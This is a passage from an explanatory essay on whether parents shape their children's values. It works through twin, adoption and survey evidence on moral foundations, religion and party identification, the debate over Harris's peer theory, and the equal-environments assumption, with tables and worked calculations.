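If the average correlation between items (r) is 0.25, a four-item scale has a reliability of 0.57, about what the German authoritarianism scale achieved, and a two-item scale has a reliability of 0.40. The expected twin correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the reliability. The table applies this to a hypothetical moral foundation with a genetic share (A) of 0.40 and a shared-environment share (C) of 0.10. The last column shows the chance that a study of 500 identical and 500 fraternal pairs would find a significant difference between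 the two groups' correlations.

| Scale | rMZ | rDZ | A | C | E | Chance of detecting A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measurement error | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 97% |
| Four items | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 48% |
| Two items | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 25% |

A study with two items would miss a substantial genetic influence three times out of four. Noise could also explain the apparent instability, because even if nobody's moral views had changed, a two-item score and a four-item score from different years would correlate at no more than 0.48, the square root of the product of their reliabilities (0.40 × 0.57).

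Haidt's criticism therefore seems right, and the 2017 results are weak evidence against heritability. But correcting for error gives the heritability of whatever the questions have in common, which may not be the moral concern they are meant to measure. For example, some people tend to agree with any statement, and that tendency may also be heritable. Zakharin and Bates's earlier paper, *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021), found that all the existing models of the questionnaire fitted poorly, so they had to develop a new one.

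Both sides were arguing about genes, but the data are even less informative about the home. With 250 identical and 250 fraternal twin pairs and four items per moral foundation, the margin of error on C, the share of variation attributed to the shared environment, is about 0.27 either way. Such a study could not distinguish a home effect on fairness as large as the one on political attitudes from no effect at all.

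### Moral dilemmas

Smith and one of his co-authors, Peter Hatemi, later used moral dilemmas instead and found consistent, significant heritability (*Are moral intuitions heritable*, 2020). Critics and defenders of moral foundations theory thus agree that genes influence moral judgment, but they still dispute the questionnaire and the theory behind it.

Timothy Bates, who co-wrote the two papers on moral foundations, has also studied utilitarian thinking among Australian twins. According to PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins answered questions about two beliefs. Heritability was 58 percent for the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally, whether or not they are family, and 42 percent for the belief that harming some people is acceptable for a greater good. The shared environment had minimal influence on either.

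Mothers and their young children tend to agree on moral dilemmas. Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues (2019), in *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers*, told 56 German children aged three to six stories in which a ball rolls toward a group of children, and asked, for instance, whether someone should divert it so that it hits only one child. Months later, the mothers answered the same questions on paper. Mothers and their own children agreed on 71.1 percent of the answers, compared with 57.5 percent for randomly matched pairs, and the correlations between their answers to single dilemmas ranged from 0.34 to 0.40.

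Genes alone could produce a correlation of 0.36 only if heritability were about 0.72, which is higher than either figure for the Australian twins, so the mothers' influence probably played a part. But with only 56 pairs, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.12, which genes alone could produce with a heritability of 0.24. The children were also in kindergarten, much younger than the age at which the home's influence on religion and politics fades.

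Studies of both religion and politics compare childhood or adolescence with adulthood, and one meta-analysis of political attitudes alone covers 12,000 twin pairs. No comparable body of evidence shows what happens to moral values over the same period. The Minnesota adoptees answered questions about retribution and egalitarianism, which are moral questions too, but no one has measured their parents' influence on how much they value care or loyalty.

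### Endorsing a value and acting on it

The German twins rated how strongly they agreed that obedience and discipline are the keys to a good life, but nobody measured how obedient they were. A person can approve of kindness in a questionnaire and be unkind at home, and a child can say the ball should be diverted without having to hurt anyone. People also tend to give the answer they think is respectable. Twins who learned the same idea of respectability from their parents would give similar answers, raising C, even if their behavior had little in common.

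Ratings by friends and relatives, who see some of what a person does, help a little. The earlier German study combined these ratings with the twins' own answers, and identical twins still correlated at 0.88 on authoritarianism after correction for measurement error. But friends, too, mostly hear opinions, so a man who talks about discipline will seem authoritarian to them whether or not he practices it.

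Kleppesto and colleagues came closer to measuring behavior in their study of Norwegian twins by asking how often people had donated blood or given money to a stranger who needed it. The answers are still self-reports, and their internal consistency was only 0.42, lower than for either of the German scales. Part of the reason may be that different good deeds depend on different circumstances, such as health or income, so a generous person with anemia may be unable to give blood.

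Official records avoid this problem, and the Swedish adoption studies that used them did find that the home had effects. But voting, running for office and staying out of prison depend on opportunity and habit as well as values.

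## Agreement between parents and grown children, and change between generations

For more than half a century, survey researchers have asked parents and their children the same questions and compared the answers. Most parents supply both genes and upbringing, so this comparison can't separate their effects. But the surveys can include large numbers of ordinary families, whereas twin and adoption studies need unusual ones. The surveys can also show whether a whole generation has moved away from the last one, which estimates of heritability or shared environment (C) cannot.

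### Agreement and chance

Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* includes a 2019 survey of 1,811 pairs of one parent and one teenager aged 13 to 17. Of the parents who identified with or leaned toward the Republican Party, 81 percent had a teenager who did too. Among Democratic parents, the figure was 89 percent.

These percentages look less impressive beside the agreement that chance alone would produce. If p is the share of parents in a category and q the share of children in it, parents and children paired at random would agree at a rate of

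p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

With two parties of equal size, parents and teenagers would agree 50 percent of the time by chance. If every teenager who did not share the parent's party leaned toward the other one, overall agreement was about 85 percent, or 70 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The correlation is also about 0.70.

The same survey asked about religion, and a 2015 survey asked adults which religion they grew up in and which they have now. The table compares the agreement in both surveys with what chance would produce, assuming that about 45 percent of Americans were Protestant, 20 percent Catholic and 25 percent without a religion. These are round figures for adults in those years, so they fit the teenagers less well. The last two columns show how far agreement rises above chance, as a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

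| Religion of parent or home | Teens who share it | Adults who kept it | Chance | Teens, share of distance | Adults, share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 82% | 79% | 45% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Catholic | 81% | 62% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| None | 86% | 62% | 25% | 0.81 | 0.49 |

Protestants seem to keep their religion best, partly because the category is large. Someone who leaves a Baptist church for a Lutheran one still counts as Protestant. After accounting for chance, the three groups of adults are fairly close.

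Parents' desire to pass on their religion seems to matter less than one might expect. In 2022, 70 percent of white evangelical parents told Pew that it was extremely or very important for their children to share their religious beliefs, compared with 8 percent of parents without a religion. Yet in the 2019 survey, 80 percent of evangelical parents had evangelical teenagers, and 86 percent of parents without a religion had teenagers without one. This compares groups, so it doesn't show that effort is useless within a family. Evangelical parents may also have the harder task, since a teenager can have no religion without doing anything.

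Agreement is much lower when the parents differ. Among adults who grew up with one Catholic parent and one parent without a religion, 32 percent were Catholic, about half the rate for people from wholly Catholic homes. Parents who differ may teach the faith less consistently. But Catholics who marry non-Catholics are probably less devout to begin with, and their children may inherit part of that difference.

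### When people leave

Teenagers agree with their parents while living at home, but twin studies suggest that this is a poor guide to what they will believe later. Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, found that most Americans who leave their childhood religion do so by age 30. Hinduism Today's *Why Do Some People Stay in Their Religion and Others Leave?* (2025) reports that 56 percent of adults still identify with their childhood religion, while 35 percent have switched, including 20 percent who now have no religion. The remaining 9 percent grew up without a religion and still have none, according to Christian Today's *New study uncovers why some people leave their childhood faith*. About two thirds of Americans therefore still have the religion, or lack of one, that they were raised with.

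People who remembered good religious experiences in childhood were the most likely to have stayed, and those who remembered bad ones were the most likely to have left. But people who have left a church have reason to remember it unkindly, which weakens this evidence. The Minnesota twins' recollections have a similar problem.

Switching has also reduced the share of adults who have a religion. Besides the 20 percent who moved from a religion to none, 15 percent made some other change, such as joining a different religion or acquiring a first one. Even if all of that 15 percent had grown up without a religion, only 24 percent of adults would have started with none, compared with the 29 percent who have none now. The actual drop is probably larger than this five-point difference, because many of the 15 percent must have moved between religions.

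### Following families over time

For politics, the longest-running evidence comes from a survey by Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi, who turned it into a panel by having researchers return to the same young adults and parents. The panel had completed three waves by 1984. In *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, Ojeda and Hatemi (2015) report correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between parents' and children's party in this literature. They also quote the 2009 conclusion of Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers that direct transmission from parent to child "withstands an extensive set of controls."

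Controlling for things like income or education does not remove the influence of genes, but this matters less for party affiliation than for most attitudes. The heritability of party affiliation among the Virginia twins was 0.14, so genes should contribute about half of that, or 0.07, to the correlation between a parent and a child. In the same sample, the correlation between children's party and their mother's was 0.39, which leaves about 0.32 for everything else the mother and the home supplied.

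According to adambrown.info's reading notes on Niemi and Jennings's 1991 paper, *Issues and Inheritance in the Formation of Party Identification*, the family largely sets a person's first political direction and still matters later, though less, as people's own views on issues move some of them to another party. Parents' party explained less of people's preferences among presidential candidates, and issues explained more. The twin results suggest why some people switch. Opinions on issues are more heritable than party labels, so a daughter who inherits a Democratic label and a conservative temperament has a reason to change parties.

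As expected, the correlation between parents and children is lower in the surveys with older children. It was about 0.70 for Pew's teenagers, 0.46 with mothers for a sample averaging 25 years old, and 0.39 for the Virginia children, who averaged about 35. But the surveys also used different answer scales and took place at different times. Pew's survey took place in 2019, the second in 2006 and 2008, and the Virginia survey in 1988. American parties grew further apart over those decades, which may have made children more likely to adopt their parents' party.

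### Knowing a parent's party and adopting it

Ojeda and Hatemi argue that for parents to pass on their party, a child must first perceive what it is and then choose to adopt it. Most research on families instead treats agreement as transmission. Ojeda and Hatemi imagine two Republican parents with two Republican children. The daughter knows how her parents vote and wants to do the same. The son wrongly believes that they are Democrats and becomes a Republican to defy them. A researcher who measured only agreement would count both children as cases of transmission, although only the daughter took her party from her parents.

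Testing this requires a survey in which children say which party they think each parent supports. Two surveys had included this question, the Virginia study and a national study of young Americans and their mothers. The researchers sorted the answers into Republican, Democratic and neither. The first four rows of the table give their results, and the last three are calculated from those by division.

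| | Virginia, mothers | Virginia, fathers | National, mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the parent's party, and shares it | 46.5% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Right, but does not share it | 23.3% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Wrong, and shares the party imagined | 18.5% | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| Wrong, and does not share the party imagined | 11.7% | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| Step one: right about the parent's party | 70% | 69% | 67% |
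| Step two: shares it, if right | 67% | 67% | 73% |
| Shares the imagined party, if wrong | 61% | 61% | 61% |

Ojeda and Hatemi emphasize that fewer than half of children both know their parent's party and adopt it, and argue that this overturns a core assumption of the field. The baseline matters here too. In Virginia, 39 percent of the children were Republican, 25 percent Democratic and 36 percent neither. If the parents' real and imagined parties had the same distribution and all three were unrelated, they would coincide only

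0.39³ + 0.25³ + 0.36³ = 0.12

or 12 percent of the time. The observed 46 percent is nearly four times that. It is also a demanding standard, because a mother who says her vote varies and a son who thinks she usually votes Republican count as a failure of perception. The two surveys do show that a good deal of agreement between parents and children is accidental, and that about three children in ten are wrong about a parent's party.

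Children's beliefs about their parents' party predicted the children's own party much better than the parents' actual party did. In the Virginia data, with other characteristics held constant, a difference of one standard deviation in what a child believed about the mother's party went with a 15-point difference in the chance that the child usually supported Democrats. The same difference in the mother's actual party went with a 1-point difference. Alan Acock and Vern Bengtson had reached a similar conclusion about political attitudes in 1980, in a study of 446 sets of parents and children in Los Angeles. They concluded that what children think their parents think, rather than what the parents actually think, predicts the children's attitudes.

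The correlations appear to support a chain from the mother's party to the child's belief about it, and from that belief to the child's own party. The correlation was 0.70 for the first link and 0.51 for the second. If all the resemblance passed along this chain, the mother's party and the child's should correlate at 0.70 × 0.51, or 0.36. The observed correlation was 0.39.

However, people tend to assume that those close to them agree with them, and a different story fits the same numbers exactly. Suppose that children get their party from their mothers in some way that has nothing to do with what they believe about her, which gives the correlation of 0.39. Suppose also that a child's belief about the mother depends on her real party, with a weight of 0.59, and on the child's own party, with a weight of 0.28. Then belief and the mother's party correlate at

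0.59 + 0.28 × 0.39 = 0.70

and belief and the child's party correlate at

0.28 + 0.59 × 0.39 = 0.51

just as in the survey. In this version the child's belief has no effect on the child's party at all. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and correlations from a single round of questions cannot say where. Researchers would need to ask children about their parents' party before the children had settled on one, and then go back to them.

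Two further results give the chain some support. Children who remembered hearing more political talk at home were better at identifying their mother's party, but no more likely to adopt the party they thought she had. Children who felt supported by their parents more closely matched the party they thought their parents had, but were no better at identifying it. One of the three questions about support was whether the parents would lend them a few hundred dollars. Both results are what one would expect if talk informs children and affection motivates them to follow their parents, though affectionate children may also be quicker to assume that their parents agree with them.

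A father whose son ends up in the other party may have failed to persuade him, or may never have made his own views clear. Pew found that only 16 percent of parents thought it very or extremely important for their children to share their political views, so some children probably misperceive their parents' views because the parents never tried to make them known.

### Parents, friends and grandparents

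For *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (2026), Tamariz, Walker and colleagues asked 1,905 students at the University of Western Australia 27 questions about religion, politics, the environment, health and leisure. The students then sent the survey to their parents, grandparents and two close friends, and the researchers combined the answers into eight scores.

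The first two columns below give the correlations between students and one parent or one friend. The next two come from a model of the 582 students who recruited at least one parent and one friend. They show, in standard deviations, how strongly the parents' average score predicts the student's when friends' scores are held constant, and how strongly friends' scores predict it when the parents' are held constant.

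| | Parent | Friend | Parents, friends held constant | Friends, parents held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Politics (left to right) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Environmentalism | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Health habits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Screen use | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Social life | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Music | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
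| Reading | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Students resembled their parents clearly more than their friends only on religion. On politics they resembled both about equally, and on music and reading they hardly resembled either. The figures for resemblance to parents on religion and politics nearly match the 0.57 and 0.32 found in an American survey of students that the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues published in 1982. Resemblance to friends on religion has roughly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.41. But the earlier figure came from only 98 students, and the new sample included international students, who may have recruited friends from their own country and faith.

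Students also resembled their grandparents, with a correlation of 0.43 for religiosity among the 223 students who recruited at least one grandparent. Parents accounted for almost all of this resemblance. Once the model held parents and friends constant, the coefficient for grandparents' religiosity was only 0.06, not significantly different from zero. Environmentalism was an exception, at 0.17, possibly because students persuaded their elders. Parents, who were mostly in their fifties, still correlated at 0.54 with their own parents on religiosity, compared with 0.63 between students and parents in the same families. Much of the family resemblance in religion therefore seems to last into middle age.

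Tamariz and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causes. For parents, the obvious problem is that they share genes with their children. If religiosity has a heritability of 0.44, as it did for the Minnesota men at 33, genes would account for about 0.22 of the 0.59, and for more if the parents had chosen each other for their faith. For politics, a heritability of 0.40 would account for 0.20 of the 0.31. Most of the parents' apparent influence on religion would remain, but only about a third of their apparent influence on politics.

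People choose their friends, which makes it hard to tell how much friends influence them. A student who grew up left-wing looks for left-wing company, and the friends' views then predict the student's without having changed them. This sorting goes far enough that, in religiosity and politics, students' friends resembled even the students' parents and grandparents, whom many of the friends can hardly have known. People who barely meet cannot have persuaded each other, so the likeness must come from something they share, such as a neighborhood, a nationality or a church. That shared background also accounts for an unknown part of the students' resemblance to their friends and parents.

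The sample also distorts the results. Nearly three quarters of the students were women, all attended one university, and most recruited few relatives or none. Students on poor terms with their parents were presumably less likely to send them a questionnaire, which would make families look more alike than they are.

### When a whole generation moves

The Australian researchers also classed students, parents and friends as above or below the average score, and estimated how often students fell on each side. The table gives the percentages their estimates imply.

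| Parents and friends | Students who are religious | Students who are right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| Both above average | 70% | 54% |
| Parents only | 52% | 33% |
| Friends only | 28% | 35% |
| Neither | 10% | 14% |

Having religious rather than nonreligious parents raises a student's chance of being religious by 42 percentage points, which is a strong resemblance. But the students as a group had moved away from religion and to the left of their families. Among students with religious parents and friends, 30 percent were not religious, while only 10 percent of those with nonreligious parents and friends were religious. Among students with right-wing parents and friends, 46 percent were left-wing, while 14 percent of those with left-wing parents and friends were right-wing. A single survey can't rule out that some students will shift back as they age.

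A correlation does not measure such a shift. If every student became less religious by the same amount, each would keep the same place relative to the others, and the correlation with parents would not change. A, C and E would not change either, because they describe only the differences between people. Suppose that half of one generation attends church, and that the next generation's inclination to attend is uniformly half a standard deviation lower. Attendance would drop from 50 to about 31 percent, while C would stay the same.

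For comparison, when C is 0.10, a home would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations from the average to shift a child by half a standard deviation, and only about one home in 18 is that far from the average in a given direction. An influence that reaches everybody can therefore produce a shift that few individual homes produce, even on a trait where twin researchers find almost no effect of the home.

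A large difference between societies is easy to miss even in a study that covers both. Germany was two countries from 1949 to 1990, with different schools, newspapers and governments. If researchers had pooled twins from the two sides, any difference in average attitudes would have counted as shared environment (C), because twins almost always grew up on the same side. But a difference of half a standard deviation between two equal halves of the population would have added only about 0.06 to C.

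Shifts in the average are hard to measure. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (Kashima, 2014) reviews the methods and describes a study of American books in which words for moral virtues, such as honesty and courage, became less common over the twentieth century. Word counts reflect what authors and publishers produce, which may differ from what people value. Repeated surveys are more direct, but researchers disagree over how to interpret them. One group found little evidence that American high school students had come to think better of themselves and regarded changes under 0.20 standard deviations as trivial. Another group analyzed the same surveys and noted that many of the changes were highly significant. For a trait with a C of 0.04, a change of 0.20 standard deviations across a generation is as large as the effect of growing up in a home one standard deviation above average.

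Genes change too slowly to explain a decline in religion within one lifetime, so such shifts must come from the environment, however heritable religiousness is among people of the same age. The shifts do not show which part of the environment is responsible. It could be schools, television, prosperity, laws or parents. If most parents stopped saying grace in the same decade, the change would be common to nearly every home and so would not show up in C.

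Parents' influence may be easier to see when their values differ from those of the people around them. Ojeda and Hatemi cite research by Klaus Boehnke and colleagues, who found that parents pass on their values more strongly when those values are far from their society's average, and weakly or not at all when they are close to it. A family with ordinary views teaches what the child would have picked up from neighbors and teachers anyway, so its influence is harder to detect than that of a devout family in a secular town, which teaches something the child will hear from few other people.

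## The dispute over whether parents matter

Judith Rich Harris, an American writer of psychology textbooks, made the best-known case against parental influence. Her 1995 article *Where Is the Child's Environment?* won a prize sponsored by the American Psychological Association, and she called her acceptance speech *Don't Blame Your Parents* (1998). Her book *The Nurture Assumption*, published the same year, presented the argument to general readers. She was writing mainly about personality, so each step of her argument has to be checked separately for values.

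Older research had found that affectionate parents tend to have well-adjusted children and harsh parents tend to have aggressive ones. She started from a weakness in this research that her critics also accept. Affectionate parents may pass on genes for an easy temperament, and a child who bites and screams can make a patient parent harsh.

Harris then turned to twins and adoptees. If the home shaped personality, children who grew up together would be more alike than their genes predict, and adopted siblings would resemble each other. Adopted siblings hardly do, as the Texas adoptive families showed. Plomin and Kawakami (2025), in *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development*, restate the finding that adults from one family are alike in personality and mental illness because of shared genes rather than a shared home.

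She concluded that the home leaves little lasting mark on adult personality. This is somewhat stronger than the data allow, since even a small shared-environment estimate (C) is compatible with a modest effect, and C misses anything parents do that makes their children differ. Harris (2000), in *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, wrote more cautiously that genes and other confounding factors make it impossible to reject the hypothesis that parenting has no long-term effects. This claim concerns the quality of the evidence and leaves room for effects that nobody had yet measured well.

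This step is even weaker for values. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Long Shadow of The Nurture Assumption*, which is largely sympathetic to Harris, notes that the 2015 meta-analysis attributed 35 percent of the variation in religion to the shared environment. That average includes teenagers, but the Minnesota adoptees still resembled their adoptive parents politically after age 30. Harris also argued that each influence on a child works only within its own domain, so what children learn at home governs how they behave at home. That is hard to reconcile with the Swedish adoptees who ran for office after an adoptive parent had done so, because local politics takes place outside the home.

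### The case for peers

Genes account for only about half of the variation in personality, and Harris argued that peers account for much of the rest. Children learn how to behave outside the home from other children, much as immigrants' children pick up the local accent from playmates.

Twin studies give this step no special support. Suppose that peer groups account for a share P of the variance in some trait, and that the groups of two twins correlate at k. If a group makes its members alike, peers add

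k × P

to the correlation between twins of either kind, and the ACE model counts all of it as C. Twins are the same age and usually attend the same school, so k can't be close to zero. With P at 0.40 and k at 0.50, peers alone would produce a C of 0.20, well above what studies of adult personality find. A low C therefore counts against this sort of peer influence as well as against parents.

Harris answered that children take on their group's norms but also come to differ within the group, as when one becomes the leader and another the clown. Taking on different roles would make twins less alike and so add to E. In her 2000 article she conceded that this part of the theory was "still largely untested". It fits a low C, but so do other explanations, such as illness, luck, or parents who affect each child differently.

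Friends resemble each other in their values, as the Western Australian students did, but this is weak support for Harris because people may choose friends who already share their values.

The theory also assumes that the variation genes and parents leave unexplained has a social cause. Plomin (2022), in *Nonshared environment*, challenges this with evidence from the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces by cloning itself and needs no maternal care. Researchers raised genetically identical mollies alone in identical tanks. The fish already differed in swimming speed on the first day, and the differences grew over the next ten weeks. Neither parents nor peers can have caused them. Plomin suggests that random biological processes also create differences between people. Identical twins, for example, differ by an average of five mutations that arose early in their development. If part of E comes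 from such processes, peers can explain less of it.

### What Harris's critics replied

Eleanor Maccoby, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, objected to how people were interpreting twin studies. In *Parenting and Its Effects on Children* (2000), she accepted that genes affect both children's behavior and how their parents treat them. But she argued that knowing the strength of genetic influence is not enough to work out the strength of environmental influence, and that trying to do so can systematically underestimate parents' influence. For example, parents may talk more to a talkative toddler than they would to a quiet one. If the extra conversation makes the child more sociable, the parents have had an effect. But identical twins would draw out similar amounts of conversation, so a twin study would count much of that effect as genetic.

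Two economists built a formal model of a related idea. In Lizzeri and Siniscalchi (2007), in *Parental Guidance and Supervised Learning*, a child repeats a task without knowing the best way to do it, and a parent who does know can soften the consequences of mistakes. If X is the correct action, b the child's action and a the parent's correction, the child's loss is

(X + a − b)²

Suppose X averages 0 and the child believes it is 10. Without help, the loss is about 100. A parent who corrects half of the error sets a at 5, which reduces the loss to 25. But the child sees only the softened outcome, so he learns from 5 instead of 0. If he gives equal weight to his old belief and the new evidence, he moves to 7.5 instead of the 5 he would have reached alone. Parents who care about the child both now and later will soften part of each mistake but never all of it.

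The parent in this model affects the child, yet the model can reproduce the finding that twins raised apart are as alike as twins raised together. In the model, adoptive parents shelter children more on average, so adoptees learn less from the outside world and stay closer to the abilities they were born with, which makes separated twins more alike. Parents also treat identical twins more similarly than fraternal ones. The model is seriously incomplete as an account of values, though, because it leaves out teaching and example, the usual ways of passing on a religion, and assumes that there is a correct answer for the child to discover.

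Maccoby also replied to the skeptics in *Contemporary research on parenting* (2000), written with W. Andrew Collins and three other psychologists. The paper cited research that measures parenting directly within genetic designs, compares how children with different dispositions respond to the same treatment, and tracks changes in children after their parents change their behavior. The most convincing of these studies are experiments in which researchers train some parents and not others, because genes cannot explain the difference between the groups. However, these experiments have mostly measured young children's behavior, and few have followed the children into adulthood.

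*How Much Do Parents Matter?* (VanDeVelde, 2001) reports that Maccoby began a lecture by saying that of course parents matter "in the way children live their daily lives". She seems to have thought the public argument had lost sight of this simpler point.

Another objection is that adoption studies, on which skeptics rely, may understate the influence of parents because adoptive homes vary less than other homes. Stoolmiller (1999), in *Implications of the Restricted Range of Family Environments for Estimates of Heritability*, estimated that family environments had about 67 percent less variance in two adoption studies, compared with an 18 percent reduction for socioeconomic status. A 67 percent reduction is roughly what would result if agencies accepted only the better half of homes. If nothing else changes, a C of 0.05 among adoptees would then correspond to about 0.14 in the whole population.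 Stoolmiller was writing about IQ and antisocial behavior, for which some homes are clearly better than others. Agencies have less reason to screen homes by politics, so the correction for political attitudes is probably smaller.

### Parents who treat each child differently

If parents treat their children differently, the effects belong in E, which is large. In 1987 Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels proposed that such differences in treatment explain why siblings turn out so unlike each other. To support this, researchers had to show that parents treat siblings differently, that these differences go with differences in how the siblings turn out, and that the link remains after controlling for genes.

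Few studies that met all of those conditions found much of an effect. *Nonshared Environment* (Turkheimer and Waldron, 2000), the 43-study review described earlier, found a median effect of under 2 percent of the variance. A ten-year study of 700 American families, designed to look for such effects, reached much the same conclusion. According to Plomin, the studies that did find an effect usually relied on one person, often a parent, to describe both the parenting and the children. The associations disappeared when different people gave the two ratings, or when researchers looked for them years later. In a recent analysis of 4,000 twin pairs, parents' reports on the children's environment from preschool to adolescence predicted only 0.2 percent of the nonshared variance in the problems the twins reported at 21.

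Parents may also be reacting to differences that already exist between their children. *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology* raises the possibility that a mother is harsher with one twin because that twin is more troubled. *Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment* argues that differences in parenting do contribute systematically to problem behavior, but it too describes nonshared influences as mostly unsystematic.

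Turkheimer thinks that the search for environmental influences was harder than people realized. Geneticists can measure the total effect of genes by studying identical twins, without knowing how any gene works. Researchers could measure the total effect of the environment just as easily if they had "environmental twins", pairs of people with identical experiences. Since no such pairs exist, they have to guess which experiences matter and measure them one at a time. He also expects any single experience to have small effects that change unpredictably from study to study, because those effects depend on everything else in a child's life.

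Still, if a factor explains 2 percent of the variance, a difference of one standard deviation in that factor between siblings could lead to a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations in the outcome.

### Identical twins and their mothers' affection

The best recent test of differential treatment, *Parenting in Childhood Predicts Personality in Early Adulthood* (Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues, 2025), found effects of about that size. It used data on 2,232 British twins from 1,116 families, whom researchers had followed since childhood. Identical twins from one family share their genes and their home, so differences in genes or home can't explain a link between the affection each twin received and how each turned out.

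When the twins were 5, and again when they were 10, interviewers asked each mother to talk about each child for five minutes. Raters who knew nothing else about the family scored the recordings for warmth and dissatisfaction. One mother called her daughter her "ray of sunshine", while another said she wished she had never had the child. At 18, each twin met a different interviewer, who rated the twin on 27 adjectives such as "curious", "diligent" and "considerate".

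The table shows how much personality at 18 differed, in standard deviations, for each additional standard deviation of affection. The last two columns repeat the comparison of identical twins, first using ratings by family members and then leaving out the 147 families with evidence of maltreatment.

| Trait at 18 | All twins | Within fraternal pairs | Within identical pairs | Identical, rated by family | Identical, no maltreatment |
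|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Extraversion | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.04 |
| Agreeableness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Within identical pairs, affection predicted openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, but its links with the other two traits were not significant. An effect of 0.13 would move a twin from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The link with conscientiousness was twice as large among all twins as within identical pairs, which suggests that genes and the shared home produce about half of the ordinary correlation between maternal affection and children's conscientiousness. This partly supports the first step of Harris's argument.

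The larger figures in the family column deserve less weight than the interviewers' ratings. Most of the family raters were mothers and co-twins, and a mother who spoke coldly of one twin at age 5 may still be judging that twin harshly at 18. A more serious problem is that excluding the maltreated children (last column) halves the effect on agreeableness and leaves only the effect on conscientiousness significant. Some of the benefit of affection may therefore come from the absence of maltreatment.

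Wertz and colleagues also tested whether the children's behavior had shaped the mothers' affection. Controlling for behavioral and emotional problems at 5 changed little, and so did controlling for the family's support at 18. But a mother may respond to qualities that a checklist of problems misses, such as how much a child likes company. On the other side, measurement error makes the effects look too small. Identical twins' scores for affection correlated at 0.53. If the measure had a reliability of 0.80, the reliability of the difference between twins would be only

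(0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.57

and the true effect on conscientiousness would be about 0.23 instead of 0.13.

This result is consistent with the poor record of earlier searches. Identical twins received fairly similar affection, so their differences in it account for only about 0.8 percent of the variance in conscientiousness (0.13 squared, times 0.47). No personality trait correlated above 0.53 between twins, so E is at least 0.47, and differences in affection explain less than 2 percent of E. Wertz and colleagues compare such influences to single genes, each of which explains very little even when genes as a whole explain a lot.

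None of the outcomes was a value. Agreeableness comes closest, because interviewers judged whether the twins were considerate or spiteful from their conduct during a visit. In that respect, it is better evidence of kindness than agreement with a statement favoring kindness would be. But the twins were only 18, and in the American political data the gap between identical and fraternal twins opened only after the twins there left home. The design also can't detect the effects of anything a mother gives both twins equally, which probably includes most of what she teaches them about right and wrong.

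### Do identical twins have more similar surroundings?

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, has used the equal-environments assumption against both Harris and Plomin. If the assumption fails, and more similar surroundings add an amount d to the correlation between identical twins, then

estimated A = true A + 2d

estimated C = true C − d

A violation of 0.05 would therefore raise the estimate of A from 0.30 to 0.40 and lower the estimate of C from 0.15 to 0.10, overstating the effect of genes and understating the effect of the home.

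Mothers in the British study did treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. What matters is whether that treatment changes the trait. Suppose, as an extreme case, that fraternal twins' scores for affection did not correlate at all. The extra similarity would then add at most

0.53 × 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.009

to the identical twins' correlation for conscientiousness. A large violation would need many such differences in treatment that all pushed in the same direction, or a few with much stronger effects.

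Some parents are wrong about which kind of twins they have, which allows a neater test. If identical twins are alike because their parents think of them as identical, then identical twins whose parents think they are fraternal should be only as alike as fraternal twins. If genes are responsible, the parents' mistake should make no difference. Studies of such twins have generally found that whether they are actually identical predicts their similarity much better than what their parents believe.

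The test has limits, partly because few parents are wrong about whether their twins are identical. The Virginia correlations for conservatism were 0.65 for identical twins and 0.43 for fraternal twins. Detecting a drop from 0.65 to 0.43 would take about 80 misclassified identical pairs, and detecting half that drop would take about 270. The test also covers only treatment that depends on what the parents believe, but teachers and strangers respond to faces, and identical twins look alike whatever their parents think.

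A reanalysis of the twins Loehlin and Nichols had studied, together with a national American sample, found that the assumption is probably not strictly true for most outcomes, but that the resulting bias is likely to be modest.

### Genes that matter only in some homes

A gene may have an effect only in a certain kind of home, but the twin formulas assume that this never happens. The Creativity Post's *How to Find a Parenting Effect* quotes the geneticist Shaun Purcell as saying that an interaction between genes and the shared environment looks like A (genetic influence), while one between genes and the nonshared environment looks like E (nonshared environment).

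In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a geneticist and critic of twin studies, gives the hypothetical example of a peanut allergy that develops only in children who have a particular mutation and whose home never served peanuts early on. Identical twins share both, so they always match. Fraternal twins share the home but only sometimes the mutation, so their correlation is half as high. The formulas then give a heritability of 100 percent, even though a change in diet could prevent the allergy.

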